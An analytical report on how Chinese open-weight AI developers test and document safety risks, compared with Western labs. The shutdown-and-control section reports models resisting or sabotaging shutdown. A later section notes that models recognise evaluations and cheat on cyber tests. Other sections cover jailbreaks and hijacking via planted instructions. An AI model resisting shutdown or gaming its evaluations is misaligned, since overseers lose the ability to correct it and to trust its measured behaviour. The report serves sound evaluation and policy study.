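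The *Nature* paper also openly discusses the dangers of publishing weights. The team wrote that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning made such plans more practical. They added that fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections. These warnings suggest that DeepSeek's researchers had thought about serious misuse and believed it could happen.

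The published safety evaluation is much weaker evidence that R1's developers thought about safety before releasing the model. It compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a month after R1's weights came out, so at least that part of the evaluation can't have informed the decision to release them. *Nature*'s news coverage also reported that the team added safety information in response to the reviewers' comments. The evaluation mostly tested whether R1 would answer harmful requests, and didn't measure how much closer R1 could bring someone to making a biological weapon or breaking into a network.

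DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, less than eleven weeks after the *Nature* paper. Its documentation, as Transformer pointed out, didn't mention safety evaluations. A lack of capacity doesn't explain this well, because DeepSeek had already written its questions, chosen its benchmarks and built the tools to run them. Testing the new model the same way should have taken fairly little work. DeepSeek may have done so privately, but publishing the figures would then have taken little more than another table.

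V4 Pro, a much stronger model, followed in April 2026, well within the period SemiAnalysis studied. As SemiAnalysis found of major Chinese developers in general, DeepSeek hadn't published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. If the below-threshold explanation is right, documentation should grow as models get stronger. But DeepSeek's fullest safety evaluation is of the oldest reasoning model in the series, and DeepSeek published it when a journal's reviewers asked for it.

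### Qwen, Kimi and GLM

Alibaba's safety documentation didn't grow steadily either. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) included a short evaluation of how often the model gave harmful answers about illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy, compared with GPT-4 and a Mistral model. The report for the much stronger Qwen3, published in May 2025, had no such evaluation. That September, Alibaba published a separate family of filtering models, Qwen3Guard, with a technical report on how well they detect harmful text. Businesses can add these filters to their own services, so Alibaba was plainly doing some safety work, but Qwen3Guard doesn't show what Qwen3 can do without a filter.

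Moonshot did better with Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2 Thinking. It released the weights in July 2025, and the technical report published later that month has a section on safety. Moonshot attacked K2 and several rival open models with automated prompts and reported how often each model passed. Some prompts asked for harmful material directly, while others disguised the request or approached it gradually over several turns. These tests have the same limits as other refusal tests of downloadable models. Still, Moonshot, a startup with fewer resources than Alibaba, included a safety section in the same year that Alibaba left one out.

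Zhipu's GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026, is the most interesting case because Zhipu published figures on a capability that could cause catastrophic harm. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% on its debut. On ExploitBench, a test of complex reasoning about vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's score.

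Zhipu also ran trials in which two universities and several Chinese security companies used the model to search for flaws in other people's software. ChinaTechNews describes these as red-teaming, though the partners weren't testing whether the model itself would misbehave. They verified 2,436 flaws across 269 major projects. More than 1,000 were of medium or high risk, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Finding such flaws lets defenders repair them, but it also lets an attacker with the same model break into the software.

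Zhipu can't claim it was unaware of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities, as it might have with GLM-5.2, because it measured them and carried out a security review before the release. But the published scores served mainly to advertise the model. A dangerous-capability evaluation would also cover what an attacker could do after removing the refusals, how much that adds to existing tools, and what score would have led Zhipu to keep the weights private. The commercial explanation predicts this sort of documentation, because customers who buy security software want high scores. But a developer that took the risk seriously might publish the same scores, so they are only weak evidence for the commercial explanation.

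### Developers outside China

OpenAI set the standard for documenting an open release when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It released them with a model card and a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed that attackers would retrain the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so they did it first. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology tasks, with web browsing, and on hacking exercises in a coding environment.

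The most dangerous versions OpenAI could make still performed worse than its o3, a closed model that it had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology they did slightly better than existing open-weight models, so by OpenAI's account the release added a little to what anyone could already download. This is the most useful kind of test for an open-weight model because it measures the model in a form an attacker might use. It requires skilled researchers and a lot of computing power. OpenAI had both, as well as biology and cyber tests it had already built for its closed models.

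Meta reported its safety tests in more detail for Llama 3 than for Llama 4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two studies that compared people working with and without the model. In one, 62 volunteers attempted hacking tasks, and in the other, small teams planned fictional chemical or biological attacks. Neither study found a significant improvement from using Llama. The model card for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, describes tests for the same kinds of risk and gives conclusions, but no figures that an outsider could examine.

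Mistral, a French company, resembles the Chinese startups more closely. When it announced its first model in September 2023, it said plainly that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanisms. Its June 2025 technical report on Magistral, a reasoning model whose smaller version has open weights, covers mathematics, coding and training methods but includes no dangerous-capability results.

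American companies that keep their weights closed have also released models without safety documentation. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki, lists two cases from 2025: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report. Google published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI, which has a large safety staff, gave the below-threshold explanation, saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need a system card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later, roughly the median delay that SemiAnalysis found in China.

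These lapses were less serious than similar lapses with open-weight models, because the companies could still change or withdraw the service. But they do show that documents can be missing at launch outside China too.

### Nationality, openness or distance from the frontier

As The Indian Express notes, SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6% has no baseline. OpenAI and Google also release small models and dated versions without a new system card for each, so by the same method they would score well below 100%, though surely well above the Chinese figure in recent years.

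The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (July 2025) is a smaller but more helpful comparison. It assessed seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four were two American companies, xAI and Meta, and two Chinese ones, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Zhipu and DeepSeek both received failing overall grades. The institute cautioned that its grades depend partly on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. That might explain a low grade for having no public whistleblowing policy, for example, but it is less of an excuse for publishing weights without testing what they can do.

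The SemiAnalysis count allows a rough test, within China, of whether open weights explain the sparse documentation. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, startups that mostly publish their weights, had safety results for 20 of 317 releases, or 6.3%. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had them for 11 of 540, or 2.0%. The startups' rate is about three times as high, the opposite of what we would expect if publishing weights went with carelessness about documentation.

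The comparison between large companies and startups is imperfect. Alibaba is one of the world's most prolific publishers of weights, so the large companies can't be treated as a group that keeps its models closed. They may also split their models into more sizes and versions. Suppose each distinct model accounts for six releases at a large company and two at a startup, and every result belongs to a different model. The difference would then almost disappear, with results for 11 of 90 models (about 12%) at the large companies and 20 of roughly 159 (about 13%) at the startups.

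Even so, the result counts against the capacity explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have far more money and staff than the startups, so they should disclose much more if resources were the main obstacle. They disclose less according to the raw figures, and about the same amount according to the adjusted ones. Resources still matter for expensive work like OpenAI's fine-tuning tests, but they can't explain why rich companies leave out a simple table of refusal rates.

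The examples from outside China also suggest that openness isn't the cause. OpenAI documented gpt-oss thoroughly, and Meta ran serious studies for Llama 3. A developer that publishes weights can test for catastrophic risk beforehand and report the results.

Distance from the frontier is a better explanation for how much developers publish about safety, though an imperfect one. The three companies with the fullest documentation have spent years at or near the frontier, and they built their testing programmes for models they thought might be dangerous. Mistral trails and publishes little. OpenAI published less for GPT-4.1, which it didn't consider a frontier model. xAI is an exception, because it was close to the frontier with Grok 4 and still launched it without a model card.

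Nationality is hard to separate from distance from the frontier. Every frontier model on Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so no Chinese developer discussed here led overall, and we can't know how one that did would have behaved. Domestic rules also differ. The Future of Life Institute observed in its December 2025 edition that Chinese requirements on content labelling and incident reporting give companies there stronger baseline accountability on some measures than Western companies have. Those rules don't require a public report on whether a model can help make a weapon.

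A model can reach the frontier in one field before it does so overall, which allows a partial test of whether distance from the frontier explains the thin documentation. If it does, Chinese developers should start publishing dangerous-capability results in the fields where they catch up first. GLM-5.3 fits this prediction in cybersecurity, where Zhipu claimed a higher score than Mythos 5 and published more than it had for GLM-5.2. But this is only one case, and a high cybersecurity score also helps sell the model. Equally specific results for biological weapons would be much better evidence that a Chinese developer takes catastrophic risk seriously, because a high score there would attract few customers and cause considerable alarm.

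## Testing the released models

Zhipu published its own measurements of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but most Chinese developers have published less than that about their models. Governments, security companies and nonprofits have supplied some of the missing information, since anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking its developer. Their results are evidence on two questions that are often confused in news reports: how much harm a model could do, and how hard its developer tried to prevent it.

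### Capability and refusals

Users can remove refusals from a downloaded model, so the danger of an open-weight release depends mainly on what the model can do. A weak model poses little catastrophic risk even if it answers every malicious question, because its answers aren't much use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because CAISI didn't test any version with the refusals removed.

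Refusals are more useful as evidence of effort. Teaching a model to refuse takes data and staff time, and it can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, as DeepSeek found with R1. Refusals also stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them. A developer that trains refusals well has put effort into preventing misuse, though perhaps only to satisfy customers or regulators.

Refusals can also distort measurements of capability, because a model that declines a hacking exercise gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had this problem when it compared GLM-5.2 with American models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. CAISI deals with the problem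 by testing American models twice, once with the filters around the hosted service switched off to measure capability and once with them on to measure safeguards.

### The 2025 models

Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, security companies reported that it rarely refused harmful requests. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it harmful prompts designed to get past its safeguards, and it answered all of them, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. OpenAI's o1 answered 26% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%. The security company Enkrypt AI found R1 three and a half times as likely as o1 or Claude 3 Opus to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*.

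Both companies sell security products, so they gain when customers worry about a popular new model. But the Cisco team spent less than $50 on its tests. DeepSeek could easily have afforded the same check before publishing the weights, though cost may have ruled out more ambitious tests. Either it didn't check, or it did and thought the result acceptable.

CAISI's much larger comparison, published in September 2025, tested R1, R1-0528 (an updated version of R1) and V3.1 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American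 models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had planted to divert them from the user's task. That flaw mostly endangers the person using the agent, so it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk.

The 94% figure doesn't reflect the filter around DeepSeek's own service, because CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes. This is the right way to find out what a downloader gets, but it is a harsher test of DeepSeek's total effort, some of which went into the filter. However, DeepSeek published the weights knowing that the filter wouldn't come with them.

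These models look less alarming in their capabilities. CAISI later added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to the comparison and published the following scores. CVE-Bench and Cybench consist of hacking exercises, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 79.3 |
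| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 83.8 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 86.9 |

Every Chinese model scored below both GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking tasks. On Cybench they all scored below gpt-oss too, whose weights were already public, so the Chinese releases gave an attacker who wanted a free model little extra help with that kind of task. Kimi K2 Thinking did beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, but a developer looking at these scores in 2025 could still have honestly concluded that its model wasn't a serious cyber threat. The science scores are less reassuring, because three of the four Chinese models beat Opus 4.

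The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was testing for catastrophic risks at the same time. In July 2025 it published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, the laboratory raised concerns about recent versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. DeepSeek may have lacked the expertise for such tests, but it could have found that expertise at the laboratory.

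DIGITIMES also suggests that Chinese companies tend not to publicise risks because a model seen as dangerous has trouble winning over regulators and investors. Their silence therefore doesn't have to mean they are indifferent to the risks. CAICT may have had the same concern when it left most of the models in its July 2025 tests unnamed.

### The cyber gap in 2026

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was still well behind leading US models at hacking. CAISI (2026) estimated its score on a set of 285 difficult security puzzles at 32%, based on a sample of them. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini got the same score, Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% and GPT-5.5 got 71%.

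To summarise many benchmarks in one number, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, then rescales them so that 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 overall, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The method assumes that a single ability drives every score, which could hide a model that is unusually good at one dangerous thing. CAISI therefore fits a separate scale for cyber tasks in its GLM-5.2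 report.

GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, is the most thoroughly tested Chinese model. CAISI had found that it matched Opus 4.6 in cyber, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached nearly the same result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks across four levels of difficulty, from exercises for technically minded novices to problems that usually need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

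The same models did worse when they had to sustain an attack. AISI tests them on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they failed to stay on track in a long task.

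*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research company Irregular, describes the same weakness. Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in the range of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but found it less reliable. On two sets of long tasks, the model often started well but never finished a task.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports more favorable findings from two other companies. Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. This may not contradict the government results, because finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack, and carrying an attack through a whole network are different tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to have been close to the frontier at finding flaws but months behind at carrying attacks through whole networks.

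AISI estimates that open-weight models overall lag the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for those released between January and September 2025. It calls this lag preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. It warns that GLM-5.2's results don't predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

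The Chinese models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help a great deal with a step the model completes only occasionally, though not with a step it can never complete.

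A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable closed models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

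Ten attempts with one success are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but an attacker may not need a high one. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real networks are harder to attack than this one, which has no active defenders and doesn't penalise an attacker for setting off alarms. A failed attempt on a real company could alert it to later ones.

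### When Chinese models passed American thresholds

One way to test the below-threshold explanation is to check when Chinese models reached a level that American developers treated as needing special safeguards. The Americans might have been too cautious or not cautious enough, but their decisions are a benchmark that Chinese developers could see at the time.

GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest benchmark for cyber capability. In its system card of February 2026, OpenAI said it was treating the model, as a precaution, as its first to launch with "High" cyber capability, a level that requires extra safeguards. GLM-5.2 matched that model on AISI's short tasks in June, making it the first Chinese release to reach the threshold in a public test by a government institute. V4 Pro, two months earlier, was about as good as Opus 4.5, which came out before OpenAI had put any model at that level. DeepSeek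 could reasonably have judged V4 Pro to be below the threshold, but it would have needed tests to know.

GLM-5.2's refusals didn't make up for its cyber ability. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, even under a public jailbreak, and no publicly available attack managed to hijack it. It did better than other Chinese models in these respects, which suggests that Zhipu had worked on its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. A developer might want the model to help with such tasks because security professionals do the same work for legitimate reasons, but attackers can get the same help by not mentioning their purpose.

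ExploitBench shows the rise since then most clearly. It tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% and 24% | CAISI; AISI and CAISI jointly |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | AISI and CAISI jointly |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | Zhipu |
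| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | CAISI |

The two figures for GLM-5.2 come from reports a few weeks apart, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. The scores also include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target, in none of the 41 cases, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

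Zhipu's own score for GLM-5.3 would put it above GPT-5.5 and close to Mythos Preview. That score calls for caution, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about level with the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report but considerably weaker on a set CAISI had fixed in advance. Still, Zhipu plainly took GLM-5.3's abilities seriously. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

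Moonshot was in a more awkward position in July. Two governments had reported that Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a simulated company network, and that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying. Moonshot published the weights four days later, on the date it had announced. It could point out that the same report placed K3 well behind the leading American models. But K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2, which had already matched a model that OpenAI put in its "High" category. By the summer of 2026, a leading Chinese open-weight developer could no longer assume that its model posed no cyber threat.

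The biological threshold is harder to identify, and American developers may have reached it first. Macao News' *ChatGPT's latest model refused an order to shut itself down* (2025) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to limit its misuse for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. R1-0528, V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking all beat Opus 4 on GPQA. If general scientific knowledge were a good proxy for the ability to help with a pathogen, the explanation that Chinese models fell below the threshold would have been hard to defend by the second half of 2025.

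GPQA probably isn't a good proxy, because it also covers physics and chemistry, and answering an exam question is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. In OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss in August 2025, even the version trained for biology fell short of OpenAI's "High" level, though it slightly outperformed existing open-weight models. Most of the strongest of those models were Chinese, so Chinese models were probably below that level too at the time. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months later, so its developer couldn't rely on the same comparison.

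The evidence for 2026 is stronger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, found that the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in biology as well as cyber. If that is right, GLM-5.2 was more capable than Opus 4, released a year earlier, and had therefore passed the level at which Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

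CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI scored whether and how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the finding is evidence about Zhipu's safeguards rather than the model's biological skill. It isn't reassuring, given that Anthropic had been guarding against this kind of misuse for a year and Zhipu had published no results on it.

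The below-threshold explanation therefore fits the cyber record fairly well up to V4 Pro, and it is plausible for biology through much of 2025. From GLM-5.2 onwards, it no longer fits for cyber and looks doubtful for biology. A developer could still believe its model was safe to publish, perhaps because attackers already had something similar or because defenders needed it more. But a developer can responsibly weigh those benefits and alternatives only after measuring what the model can do.

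CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October 2026 on actual misuse of DeepSeek's models in 14 countries. The report is evidence that bad actors won't ignore a model just because it trails the best ones. However, the number of countries doesn't measure the damage or show whether the attackers would have done as well with another tool.

### Tests of shutdown and control

Tests for loss of control look at how a model behaves rather than whether it will help a criminal. Fangcun AI, a Beijing company with core staff from Tsinghua University, found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down, but rarely did so when explicitly told to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself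 or deceive people but sometimes resisted being switched off, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

These findings don't set DeepSeek apart. Palisade Research, an American safety group, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism at least once despite being told to allow shutdown. Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude complied in the same tests. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that his company wanted to highlight problems common to large models, not faults specific to DeepSeek.

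Who arranged the tests matters more for judging developers' attitudes. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model on its own initiative, without money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia's test, and Concordia says DeepSeek also promised not to change or block the results. That test covered five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

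This is better evidence of concern than anything on DeepSeek's transparency page. An indifferent company has little reason to pay outsiders to look for signs that its product resists control, and even less to give up its veto over what they publish. The promise constrained DeepSeek slightly, since Concordia could have embarrassed it by reporting a breach. In Concordia's tests, the August version of V4 Pro was also substantially safer than the April one, so DeepSeek had improved the model's behaviour in between.

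Two things limit how much credit DeepSeek should get. The public account of the promise comes from Concordia, which was being paid and has an interest in looking independent. The April weights had also been public for at least four months by the time Concordia could compare them with the August version, so the comparison couldn't have informed DeepSeek's decision to publish them. The test shows concern about what the model does, but it doesn't show that this concern determined whether DeepSeek released it.

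Like DeepSeek, Tencent hired outsiders, working with Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American startup, to examine the risks of its Hy4 model. Zhipu worked with Concordia in September. These companies may all have turned to outside testers within a few months because they were growing more worried about risk, because officials encouraged them to, or because they wanted to match a competitor.

### How far to trust the testers

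CAISI has the most obvious conflict of interest. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced its first DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to be wary of its choice of topics and its headlines, but its measurements are easier to trust. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before testing V4 Pro and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. It also reported findings that favoured the Chinese models, including V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. AISI, which answers to a different government, independently matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model as CAISI did.

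Chinese testers also face commercial pressures. Fangcun took nothing from DeepSeek, but it develops safety products and has worked for Tencent, one of DeepSeek's competitors. Li had commercial reasons both to find problems and to avoid offending a company that might become a client. Fangcun found substantial improvement with some gaps remaining, a conclusion that would serve both interests. It might also be correct, and Concordia's findings on V4 Pro lend it some support.

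Results can also depend on whether a tester uses the weights or a hosted service. Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public API, so its findings apply most directly to DeepSeek's service. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers, and it cautions that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI's refusal tests compare Chinese weights without a filter to American services with one. This is a fair comparison of what the public can use, but it exaggerates the difference in how well the companies trained their models.

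Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because its weights weren't public when AISI and CAISI assessed it. They presumably used a hosted version, whose safeguards still didn't prevent the attempts at hacking, so Moonshot can't blame that result on a missing filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) later compared Moonshot's filtered service with the unfiltered weights, but the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched on for the service and off for the weights. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the reasoning instead of the filter.

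Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Fangcun said that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise an evaluation, so its behaviour might not match ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, or it might treat a simulated emergency as a game and behave worse than it would in a real one. Cheating can also distort capability scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score can partly reflect a model's skill at exploiting the test.

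The largest gap in the evidence concerns the strongest models. AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no test of a Chinese open-weight model released after Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both stronger than Kimi K3, and the public has had to rely mainly on their developers for information about what these models can do.

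## Checking commitments and founders' statements against conduct

Chinese developers' own accounts of their models deserve more trust if the developers have kept earlier promises. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made the most important of those promises in December 2024, weeks before DeepSeek released R1.

### The December 2024 commitments

The companies signed the commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, the think tank that announced the commitments and later tested DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models, belongs to the same ministry. Singer argues that this official backing gives the commitments weight. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge that became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms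 and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could expect some of the ideas in the commitments to become law too.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises. Signatories agree to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and a specialist team to assess risks. They agree to have red-teaming experts test each model before its release or update. They also promise to disclose their safety measures, to describe what each model can and can't do, and to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. Two more promises concern the security of data and infrastructure. The last is to research risks at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

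The commitments cover open-source models in one phrase, in which signatories promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Each company decides what is appropriate. A safety measure for a downloadable model would have to keep working after download, unless the measure is a decision not to publish the model.

The commitments set no level of risk at which a company must stop. Signatories promise only to set "realistic" risk baselines, and the Chinese phrase means baselines that suit actual needs. The commitments include no deadlines or penalties, and no outside body has the power to check compliance. For large models, the signatories prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitments don't mention weapons or cyberattacks.

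A revised version partly filled this gap in July 2025. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from a network of Chinese safety institutions, added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. It also dropped the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents, the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure, testing and verification, but the framework doesn't name any companies. That month, DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly described how they had carried out the original commitments, but these self-reports are weak evidence that they did the work well.

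### How the Seoul commitments differ

Seven months before the Chinese companies signed, 16 companies, including Zhipu, had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. The UK government later added more organisations to the list, so the comparison below uses the original signatories.

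| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only models that match or exceed the most advanced | AI models in general |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release, including foreseeable misuse | Red-team before release or update, with no list of severe risks |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | Set "realistic" baselines |
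| If the risk is too high | Don't develop or deploy the model | No promise |
| Open weights | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Internal organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Appoint a leader and a specialist team |
| Transparency | Publish how the company meets the commitments, with exceptions for sensitive details | Disclose safety measures, model limits and potential risks |
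| Deadline | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The Seoul commitments are much stricter than the December 2024 commitments about what a company must do when it finds a serious risk, but they cover far fewer models. A developer half a year behind the frontier could argue that none of its models counts as frontier AI. The December 2024 commitments don't have this exemption, so DeepSeek had promised to red-team V3.2 before release however far the model was from the frontier. A signatory therefore can't justify failing to test a weak model by saying it was below the threshold, even though a company can use that explanation to justify publishing one.

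Singer suggests that the Chinese commitments omit red lines because the government wanted to show that it embraced AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Companies may also have preferred commitments that left them free to release what they liked. Either motive would explain the omission, so it is weak evidence of what any one signatory believed.

### What the companies did

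The next table compares six developers' promises with the public record. "The AIIA promises" are to have a safety team, red-team models before release, disclose risks, and take appropriate measures for open-source models.

| Company | Signed | Promised | Public evidence | What outsiders can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AIIA | The AIIA promises | Published R1's safety results 240 days after its weights and none with V3.2; paid for an outside test of V4 Pro in 2026 | What it tested before each release |
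| Alibaba | AIIA | The AIIA promises | Left safety results out of the Qwen3 report; published separate filtering models | Whether a test ever delayed or changed a release |
| Moonshot | Neither original list | Nothing under either text | Published safety results for K2; released K3's weights four days after two governments reported weak safeguards | Whether anyone invited it to sign |
| Zhipu | Both | The AIIA promises, plus thresholds and a safety framework by February 2025 | Had published no framework by June 2026; delayed GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen its controls | What result would make it withhold a model |
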